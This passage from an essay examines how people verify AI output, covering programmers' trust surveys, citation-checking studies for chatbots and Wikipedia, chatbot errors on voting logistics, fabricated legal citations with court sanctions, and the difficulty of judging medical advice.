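Errors that pass quick tests could also have lowered trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 45% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 66% reported spending more time fixing such code. For example, an AI might write 100 functions, 20 of them wrong, and tests might catch 15 of the faults. The other five turn up later, when they take hours to trace. A newer model gets only 10 functions wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the tests catch only four. The programmer now has six faults to trace later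 instead of five, even though the model makes half as many errors. The survey can't show whether this happened, because Stack Overflow didn't ask about these frustrations before 2025.

Programmers may also have given AI harder work as it improved. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and an AI gets wrong 5% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 8.5%. If a better model cuts those rates to 2% and 30%, but half the tasks are now hard, the overall rate rises to 16%.

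Some evidence suggests that the work changed. By 2025, 31% of programmers were using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. But a different mix of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because opinions also fell on a question that was only about complex tasks. Among people learning to program, the share who thought AI handled such tasks well fell from 41.5% to 33.7%. Perhaps they had also raised their standard for what counts as complex.

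Finally, different people may have answered each year. If the programmers who took up AI later were more sceptical, trust among users could fall without anyone changing their mind. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because practically all of the newcomers would have to lack trust. In 2024, 62 of every 100 programmers used AI, and about 27 of those 62 trusted its accuracy, assuming that only users answered the question about trust. Another 17 had started using it by 2025. Even if none of those 17 trusted it, 27 of the 79 users, or 34%, still would, and the actual figure was 33%.

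A change in who visits Stack Overflow could have had a larger effect, because the company recruits many survey respondents through its site. In 2025, about 35% of programmers said some of their visits resulted from problems with AI. People whose AI tools work well have less reason to visit, so they may be less likely to see the survey.

Subtler errors and harder tasks seem more plausible as main causes than newcomers' scepticism, but the surveys can't confirm this because they don't follow the same people from year to year or measure how often the AI was wrong. A study could do both by recording which AI-written code passed a programmer's tests and which of it later failed.

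### The 2026 survey

Use was heavy in 2026, when 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). But Stack Overflow changed its question about trust. It now asked how much people trusted AI output as part of their work, and 14,304 people chose one of these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
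| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The questions in Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys were so different that the results can't show whether trust in AI rose or fell. Stack Overflow reports that over 87% had some level of trust in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but that comparison is misleading. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, many of whom might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Only 23% trust it for many tasks. The 31% also matches neither of the figures published for 2025.

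The share of survey respondents with a favourable view of AI fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and was 62% in 2026. Among daily users, it was 71% in 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Using AI daily may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like AI may use it more.

The most popular answer about trust is the best sign in these surveys that programmers care about how easily they can check AI output. But it is self-reported, and few programmers would object to verifying output. It also doesn't show that checking has made them trust AI more, since someone could choose that answer after years of testing AI code and still expect the next piece to be wrong.

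The ways programmers use AI are consistent with their answers. When they develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. A programmer can often spot a mistake in familiar code before it does harm, but a mistake in a live system may affect customers before anyone notices it.

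## Chatbot answers with sources: checks that are offered but not always made

A proof assistant checks every proof it receives, but a chatbot answer with links gets checked only if someone opens a link and reads the page. If 10% of readers do so and catch 80% of the errors, the detection rate *d* averages 8% across all readers and is zero for those who never open a link. But everyone sees the links, so an answer could earn trust because it looks easy to check, even if nobody has checked it.

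### Wikipedia's rule and its readers

Wikipedia offered its readers this kind of check long before chatbots did. Its verifiability policy requires all material to come from reliable published sources, so that readers can check it. Quotations, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need a citation to a source that directly supports them. Whoever adds the material must supply the citation. Other editors can delete material that lacks a citation, or tag material "failed verification" if the cited source doesn't support it.

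The policy used to describe its standard as "verifiability, not truth". A reader can confirm that an article reports a newspaper story correctly and still be misled if the newspaper was wrong. Checking can also be hard, since the policy allows sources that sit behind a paywall or exist only in a few libraries. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (2015) points out that citations don't guarantee verifiability if readers can't access the sources.

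Even when sources are a click away, few readers open them. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of the English edition used references during four weeks in spring 2019. Readers opened a reference on 0.29% of page views. On 1.4% of page views on computers, they hovered over a footnote for more than a second, which displays the source's details. Of the 24 million different web addresses cited in articles, 93% received no clicks.

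Many of the clicks probably weren't made to check a claim either. Readers opened references on 0.68% of views of short articles but only 0.27% of views of comparable long ones. When an article grew substantially between autumn 2018 and spring 2019, its readers clicked less. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly open references when the article doesn't contain what they want to know. But click records can't rule out that some readers doubted the short articles and wanted to check them.

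Readers of medical articles have more reason to check, but they seem to do so mainly by looking at the footnotes. *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia* (Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) found that they viewed footnotes more often than other readers did but followed outside links less often. The paper suggests that they use links to confirm that an article has a scientific basis, without examining the sources themselves.

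Their daily averages support the first half of this more strongly than the second. On computers, readers held the pointer over a link on about 2.3% of views of medical pages, compared with 1.1% for the rest of Wikipedia, but they followed outside links on about 0.9% of views for both. The gap in clicks came mostly from phones, where the sources cited in medical articles may be awkward to read. Looking at a footnote is also a weak check. It can reveal that a claim about a drug cites only a tabloid, but it can't show whether a cited medical journal supports the claim.

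### Checks made by other people

If so few readers open the sources, their reliance on Wikipedia needs some other justification. Other people may have checked the article for them. Wikipedia's editors are the most likely to do this, but Piccardi and colleagues removed all of their activity from the click records. Wikipedia also has so many readers that even rare clicks add up to more than 14 million a month, a figure that *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) repeats from the same research.

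The same footnote is better evidence of accuracy on a popular page than on an obscure one, because even a small chance of correction per view can be enough when a page has many views. Suppose that on one view in 10,000, a reader opens the source for a false sentence, sees the problem and fixes it. After 30,000 views, the sentence has only a 5% chance of remaining. An article with 10,000 views a day reaches that total in three days. But about 83% of the articles that anyone read during the study had fewer than 300 views in four weeks, and even at 300, reaching 30,000 views would take almost eight years.

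Goodwin, in *The Authority of Wikipedia*, doubts that having many contributors is what makes Wikipedia trustworthy. Many articles seem to have had only a few editors, so they may not benefit from the programmers' rule that any bug becomes easy to find if enough people look. By one estimate, the most active 1% of editors made about half of all edits, though other researchers dispute this. The last person to edit an article may also have undone years of careful work, so the text may not reflect what most of its contributors think. Goodwin instead bases trust on the contributors' evident passion for the project. This passion helps explain why volunteers check one another's work without pay, but they can still be wrong, so readers also need evidence that the checks catch errors.

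Goodwin also warns that volunteers who tidy up a badly written Wikipedia article can remove the signs of carelessness that would have warned a reader, while leaving its errors in place. Magnus, in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, similarly argues that Wikipedia interferes, to varying degrees, with five strategies people use to judge claims from other sources. Because its articles also vary widely in quality, Magnus thinks it is a mistake to judge the encyclopedia as a whole. A chatbot writes smoothly about everything, so its prose gives readers even less warning of where it is unreliable.

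### Citations that raise trust without a check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot's answers more when they have citations. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered each in up to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number, and holding the pointer over it showed a web address. The addresses came from a web search for pages relevant to the answer for some people, and at random from searches about other participants' questions for others. After each answer, people rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

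Citations raised people's trust in answers, even when the citations were random, though random ones raised it less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even when just looking at a citation's address counted as a check. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

A random citation looks exactly like a relevant one until someone holds the pointer over it. People didn't do this for about nine answers in ten, so they couldn't tell whether the citations were relevant or random, and any trust the citations added came from their appearance. Random citations seem to have stopped adding trust once people checked them. Average trust was 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

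People also gave lower trust ratings when they checked citations, whether the citations were random or relevant. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that trusting something means monitoring it less. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations, but what they saw may also have lowered their trust, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

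The evidence that citations raise trust is also somewhat weaker than it looks. The comparison of zero, one and five citations seems to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, though each person gave about ten of them. Wrong answers also had no consequences for the participants.

### What happens when people open the links

Kim and colleagues measured reliance as well as confidence. In their experiment, which also tested the effect of explanations, half of the answers came with three links. The linked sources were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. Each question had two possible answers, so the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the reported accuracy figures.

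| | No links | Links, none opened | Links, at least one opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80.5% | 75.8% | 63.0% |

People who opened a link accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who didn't, and they spent about a minute longer on the question. Participants chose whether to open a link, so part of the difference may come from differences between the people who did and those who didn't. Those who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Some may have skimmed the page or opened one that didn't settle the question.

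Links also made people more confident in their final answers, on average, when the AI was wrong, including people who had not opened a link. For wrong answers without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale when links were present, even though the links helped some people catch errors and people accepted fewer of those answers. Some participants said sources made an answer seem more credible.

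Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 opened one every time. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people described their thoughts to a researcher while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources 64% of the time. The higher rate suggests that people check more when someone is watching. Ordinary users, who are neither watched nor paid to answer questions, might open links less often than either group.

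### Checks that fail

People may also look beyond the chatbot's own links. In *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment from May 2026, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A button under each answer opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. In total, 87% used a fact-checking tool at least once, but that figure includes people who only sent the same chatbot another message. Eighty-two people visited websites that weren't AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of the pages visited on these websites.

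People who visited more of these websites did not answer more questions correctly. This is less surprising given that the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study and Asian elephants in a 2006 study, but the elephant study became more famous, and several websites call it the first. If the chatbot answered "elephants", a person who checked could find websites that confirm the wrong answer.

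People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate. But a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the frequent users may have been better at finding answers anyway. People also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it wrote in a warm style with emojis, even though that style is no evidence of accuracy.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review, covers chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public or their staff. It distinguishes trying to check an answer from succeeding. It found little direct research on such chatbots, so most of its evidence comes from similar tasks. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but few measured whether people had doubted or checked them. When links reduce reliance, it is often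 unclear whether people read the sources or just became more suspicious.

Organisations often post a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, but the review found weak and mixed evidence that such warnings work. In one trial, a general warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in another study it helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense because a warning on every answer doesn't help people choose which ones to check.

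A chatbot's citations can be faulty. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of popular AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and statements that the sources didn't support. While preparing answers for *The Decision to Verify*, the researchers found that language models sometimes supplied broken links, so they regenerated answers until all the links worked. Some citations are to sources that don't exist, such as the invented cases that lawyers have submitted to courts.

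A broken link is the least dangerous of these faults because anyone who clicks on it will notice. A page on the right topic that lacks the specific claim takes longer to detect, since the reader has to read all of it to be sure. The hardest fault to detect is a page that supports the claim but is wrong, like the websites about elephants. Opening the link then makes the reader more confident in the error. As Fok and Weld's example of Einstein's birthplace showed, a source works best when it is trustworthy and one passage is enough to confirm the answer.

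### How often models guess

Checking matters less if a chatbot declines to answer questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The October results below are from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November result is from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

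| Model | Month | Guessed when it lacked the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

A hallucination rate of 59% leaves out every question the model got right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets six wrong and declines to answer the other four. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it gave wrong answers to six of the ten questions it didn't get right, but only about 6% of its 96 answers are wrong. A second model answers 40 correctly, gets six wrong and declines to answer the other 54. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but 13% of its 46 answers are wrong.

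The hallucination rate is more useful than the error rate for judging how a model handles questions beyond its knowledge. When a model declines to answer, the user has nothing to check and knows to look elsewhere. But a guess may look just like the model's correct answers, so the user has to check every answer to find the bad ones.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Questions about where, when and how to vote have official answers that anyone can look up, but a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the US midterm elections, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that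 some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reports comparable results on the web interface.

Suppose checking the election office's website catches every error and takes two minutes, which the voter values at $1. If the chatbot is wrong 14% of the time, the check is worthwhile when acting on a wrong answer would cost the voter more than about $7. Some wrong answers might only send a person to an office an hour before it opens. If only one in ten wrong answers causes someone to lose their vote, and the rest are harmless, the check is worthwhile for anyone who values their vote at more than about $71. With an error rate of 10%, that figure is still only $100.

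In this case, the official page that the voter opens to check the chatbot's answer also gives the answer, so the chatbot's version adds little. The chatbot can still save time by finding the page. If a voter would need five minutes to find it alone and one minute with the chatbot's link, the link saves four minutes even if the chatbot's answer is wrong. The voter only has to make sure that the page belongs to the election office and covers the current election.

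Experience is a poor substitute for this check. If errors are independent, a person who asks three questions before an election has a 64% chance of getting three right answers. By the next election, both the rules and the chatbot may have changed. Voters also never discover some errors. Someone wrongly told that registration is still open will find out when they try to register, but someone wrongly told that it has closed may stay at home and never learn that the answer was wrong.

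### Relying on a link without opening it

A voter who reads the official page can reasonably rely on what it shows. A voter who doesn't open it needs other evidence that the chatbot's answer is likely to be right. The link provides that evidence only if other people's checks expose errors, or if the provider is careful because it expects such checks.

Other people's checks help less with chatbots than with Wikipedia. Readers of a Wikipedia article share the same text, so one person's correction protects all later readers. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so someone who opens a link and finds an error protects only themselves, unless they report it and the provider fixes the cause, or someone publishes the result, as happened with the voting test.

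A provider has more reason to prevent errors if it has to pay for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that the June 2026 review discusses, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website.

Suppose a wrong answer costs a customer $500, and the airline has to repay anyone who proves the error. If one affected customer in 50 does so, each wrong answer costs the airline $10 on average, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing one. If links to the airline's written policy help one customer in five prove the error, the average cost rises to $100. The airline then has reason to take more care, which benefits even customers who never open a link. But it could also avoid some of that cost by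 leaving the links out.

Publicity can put similar pressure on providers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, though it may have planned to do so anyway. Unless some people check its links, a provider has little reason to make them accurate, because even random citations raised trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

A few people can do that checking. If an auditor opened the links for 150 randomly chosen answers and found every answer properly supported, then by the rule of three, the share of unsupported answers would be below about 2%, with 95% confidence. At two minutes per answer, the audit would take five hours, and its published result could help everyone who asks the same chatbot similar questions. The auditor would have to repeat it when the model changed.

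## Legal advice: citations are easy to check and reasoning is not

A legal brief, the written argument that one side files with a court, cites earlier decisions much as a chatbot's answer links to sources. Unlike most chatbot users, readers of a brief have good reason to look up the sources, because the opposing lawyer gains by finding a bad citation and the judge needs to know what the law is. The brief's reasoning and strategy are much harder to check than its citations.

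### One brief, four checks

Suppose the shop owner turns down the $40,000, and the owner's lawyer has an AI draft a brief that cites ten cases. The lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. A serious error of any kind costs $10,000 on average, in court penalties or damage to the owner's case. The error rates and detection rates below are illustrative.

| Question | Check | Cost | Chance of an error | Share caught | Average loss avoided |
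|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the cited cases exist? | Look them up (10 minutes) | $50 | 5% | 100% | $500 |
| Do they say what the brief claims? | Read the cited passages (1 hour) | $300 | 20% | 80% | $1,600 |
| Is the argument sound? | Have an expert work through it (8 hours) | $2,400 | 30% | 50% | $1,500 |
| Was the strategy right? | Perhaps none | – | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A check is worth doing if it costs less than the loss it avoids. A careful lawyer would therefore look up the cases, read the cited passages, and read the draft and think about it, but wouldn't pay an expert to work out the argument from scratch. Hiring the expert is worthwhile only if a flawed argument would cost more than $16,000.

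The rule can't be used to decide whether to check the strategy. A second lawyer could give an opinion on whether the owner should have taken the money, but each case happens only once, so nobody knows how often such opinions catch a mistake.

Real citations are also weak evidence of sound reasoning, although an invented case is a good reason to distrust the rest of a brief. Suppose the argument is flawed in 30% of all briefs and in 60% of those that cite an invented case. A brief that passes the ten-minute check then still has a 28% chance of a flawed argument.

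In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) matches similar errors to the checks that catch them. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published the guide, offers a free tool that checks whether a case exists. Only careful reading shows whether the case supports the point. Lawyers use a citator, which usually requires a paid subscription, to learn whether a later court has overturned the case. Spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these flaws can look like ordinary legal writing and cite only real cases.

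### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases since

The first well-known case of invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. As the federal appeals judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the citation for one of them led to a different case, so looking it up would have exposed the problem.

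When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. The programmer Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to keep lawyers from making similar mistakes, but later called that expectation naive.

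Charlotin started the database in April 2025. It had 206 cases by that July, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

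The latest figures may still rise, because Charlotin finds some cases late. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October and grew by 150 over the next six weeks. Only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be from earlier quarters.

Most of the people in these cases had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, including 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Of the 100 British entries in the barrister Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and another 18% involved lawyers acting for someone else. Lee warns that such shares don't show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how often each group uses AI.

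The consequences vary widely. In August 2026, a federal judge hearing a Delaware case let a lawyer off with a warning (Choe-Groves, 2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Vaquill found dollar amounts, which include legal fees as well as fines, in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204. Courts have also suspended lawyers, in one case for six months.

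### Errors that never reach the database

A case enters the database only if someone notices the error, a court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. US courts publish more than most, so American cases are more likely to appear. In 2025 Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases, but by November 2026 had concluded that hallucinations were not a major problem. Elrod had written in February that the problem was getting worse. The count alone can't settle this disagreement, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file or how many contain errors that no one catches.

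The database also overrepresents errors that are easy to detect. Suppose 1,000 briefs cite an invented case, another 2,000 misstate a real one and another 3,000 make a poor argument. If court decisions mention half of the invented cases, a tenth of the misstatements and none of the poor arguments, invented cases make up 71% of the entries but 17% of the faulty briefs. Poor arguments are especially likely to go unrecorded because a judge can reject one without asking whether an AI wrote it.

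Even lawyers looking for errors in an opponent's filing can miss ones that anyone could look up. In one case, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misused or misquoted authorities. The opposing lawyers had flagged one. They may have noticed others and not thought them worth mentioning, but a court that relied on opponents to report errors would still have missed most of the eight.

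This bias could also exaggerate the recent decline. If AI models stop inventing cases but continue to misstate real ones, the number of entries will fall faster than the number of errors. Elrod wrote that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations in a single reply brief, nearly all attributed to real decisions.

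### Why people skip a ten-minute check

According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases repeatedly told courts they hadn't known AI could fabricate information, or that they had thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw. Some probably hadn't known, but they also had a reason to plead ignorance, since the judges could punish them.

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a brief with fabricated quotations, filed in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The lawyer who signed it chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so ignorance can't explain what happened. He used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking their work. After the other side pointed out the fabricated quotations, he filed a corrected version within a day. But the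 judge, Will (2026), explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the correction only deleted the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. Correcting the descriptions would have meant reading the decisions, which takes much longer than deleting quotation marks.

Habit may be a more common reason for not checking. If an AI invents a case in 5% of briefs, a lawyer has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong in the first 20. By then the check may feel like a waste of time, as it did to some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed about chatbots. But when a $50 check can prevent a $10,000 loss, a lawyer would need 199 clean briefs in a row before the expected error rate is low enough to stop, which would take almost four years at one brief a week.

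Fluent text makes it easier for lawyers to keep skipping the citation check, because an invented case looks like a real one. One of the fake opinions in *Mata* even listed a real judge on its panel. Time pressure seems a weaker explanation for skipping this check, since it takes ten minutes and AI can save hours on a draft. Time pressure better explains why lawyers don't read the cases.

Scientists also skip this check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references added in 2025. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientists rarely face fines for citing nonexistent papers, but the lawyers' cases suggest that fines alone don't solve the problem.

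### How often legal research tools are wrong

Tests of AI tools avoid the database's bias because researchers choose the questions and grade every answer. In a 2025 article, Magesh and colleagues found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These tools search legal sources before they answer, so access to real cases doesn't stop an AI from making errors about them.

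*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote or reviewed 413 research questions, each with about nine requirements for a correct answer. Thirteen AI models could search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours per question. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every requirement and its citations led to the right sources.

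| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (lowest score) | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

Partial credit is so much higher because a single omission makes an answer count as wrong. If an AI meets each of nine requirements 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it meets all nine only 39% of the time. On about 30% of questions, the models missed at least one of the most important requirements, such as the central legal conclusion.

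Magesh and colleagues counted hallucinations, while Drozdov and colleagues also counted omissions, so these results don't show that legal AI has become less accurate since 2025. The tested models came out between February and June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Only 4.3% of attempts met every legal requirement but failed because of a bad citation. Other answers may have had bad citations too, but most failures involved the law itself, so someone who clicked every link would have missed most of the errors. The models got 20% of questions fully correct when there were several authorities to reconcile, compared with 30% of the others. A lawyer checking an answer to one of these harder questions has to find and compare the same authorities, so errors seem to be more common where checking takes more work.

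Experts also disagree about what counts as correct. When three lawyers graded a sample of answers against the lists of requirements, they agreed on about 83% of the individual judgements. Without the lists, they might have agreed less. The final scores came from an AI grader, which agreed with the majority of the lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

The test has no questions about strategy, negotiation or client counselling, because Drozdov and colleagues needed questions with objective answers. Its error rates therefore cover the parts of legal work where someone can show that an answer is wrong.

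### The duty to check and who pays for errors

Courts make whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it. Will explains that the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims have a basis in existing law. A lawyer can't pass this duty to a paralegal or an AI. Elrod's court considered requiring people to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules were enough. In Formal Opinion 512, which Vaquill quotes, the American Bar Association holds that the necessary level of verification depends on the tool and the task, which is similar to the arithmetic above.

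Sanctions make errors more expensive for lawyers, but a typical fine is a weak deterrent by itself. If the only penalty were a $3,000 fine and courts caught half of the briefs that cite invented cases, each such brief would cost its lawyer $1,500 on average. The $50 check would then save money only if more than one brief in 30 cited an invented case. The possibility of suspension, bad publicity and lost clients gives lawyers a much stronger reason to check.

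*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that these penalties have worked and that lawyers check AI-written briefs because the penalties outweigh the effort of checking. That may be true of most lawyers, but some still don't check. Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers in roughly the first nine months of 2026, up from 207 in all of 2025.

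Penalties also depend on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. Elrod's court fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This policy is sensible because a lawyer who expects leniency for admitting an error has more reason to report one that nobody else has noticed.

Sanctions may direct lawyers' attention to the errors that courts can easily see. A court may fine a lawyer for citing an invented case, but a lawyer who files a weak argument usually just loses, and the client bears most of the loss. A lawyer with a spare hour may best avoid a sanction by rechecking citations, even if the client would gain more from another look at the argument.

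The duty to check also limits how much time AI can save. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that verification time has to be counted against the time AI saves. If AI saves six hours of drafting, the first two checks take 70 minutes and leave a saving of nearly five hours, but an eight-hour review of the argument would take longer than the drafting time saved.

### What the client can judge

For the client, legal advice is mostly a credence good. The shop owner can look up a case with the free tool as easily as the lawyer can, but usually can't tell whether the argument is sound. The lawyer's duty partly makes up for this, because the lawyer stands to lose something if the citations are false. But this protection is limited. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which the court ordered the clients as well as their lawyers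 to compensate the other side for false citations.

People without a lawyer have to check AI advice themselves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems. A minority compared several AI models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts didn't mention any checking, though some of those people may have checked without saying so. The paper concludes that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

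Test scores are a poor guide to the quality of the legal advice that people without legal training get from AI. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that common legal tests give the AI a clear question of the kind a lawyer would have prepared. People without legal training may leave out a crucial fact because they don't know it matters. The AI could then answer their question correctly and still give them the wrong advice.

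A client might hope to benefit from both human and AI expertise by hiring a human expert and having an AI check the expert's work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested how such corrections affect trust. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with an adviser's help, and could not check the advice. In half of the groups, the adviser at first missed that a course wasn't allowed. Either the adviser later found the mistake in a rule book, an AI found it when the adviser asked for a check, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

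| Who checked the advice | Willingness to use the adviser again, no mistake (out of 7) | After a corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI, when the adviser asked | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Without an AI, trust in the adviser averaged 84.6 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. The drops were smaller with an AI involved, but those differences could be due to chance. Trust in the AI was not significantly higher among people who had seen it correct the adviser than among people who hadn't.

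Some loss of trust in the adviser was reasonable, because a missed mistake is evidence that the adviser makes them. Trust in the AI arguably should have risen slightly. Someone who initially considered every detection rate equally likely should expect the AI to catch half of mistakes, then two-thirds after seeing it catch one. People who already assumed that the AI worked had even less reason to change their minds. The experiment could also have missed a small increase in trust, since only 109 participants had an AI to rate.

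Course advice is much less serious than a lawsuit, and the AI was never wrong, so trust might change differently in a law office. But if clients react the same way, visible corrections could make better advice look worse. Suppose one lawyer makes a serious mistake in 20% of cases, and an AI catches four out of five of these mistakes, and the lawyer shows clients each correction. Another lawyer works without AI and makes a serious mistake in 10% of cases. The first lawyer's clients see a corrected mistake in 16% of cases, and only 4% of cases end with an uncorrected one. The second lawyer's clients have more than twice as many uncorrected mistakes, but may never notice them.

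## Medical advice: an AI prescriber whose supervision loosens in stages

A client who loses a lawsuit at least learns the result, but a patient who follows an AI's advice and gets better may never know whether the advice helped. Darby and Karni give a similar example of a patient who recovers after having a healthy appendix removed.

Suppose 80% of people with a certain rash recover within a month without treatment, the right cream raises that to 90%, and a wrong one does nothing. A patient thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI picked the right cream. If the rash clears within a month, the patient should raise that estimate only to 53%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to 33%.

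One recovery is weak evidence because nobody sees how the same patient would have done without the cream. Researchers compare groups of patients instead, but by the usual statistical standards they need about 200 people in each group to tell a 90% recovery rate from an 80% one.

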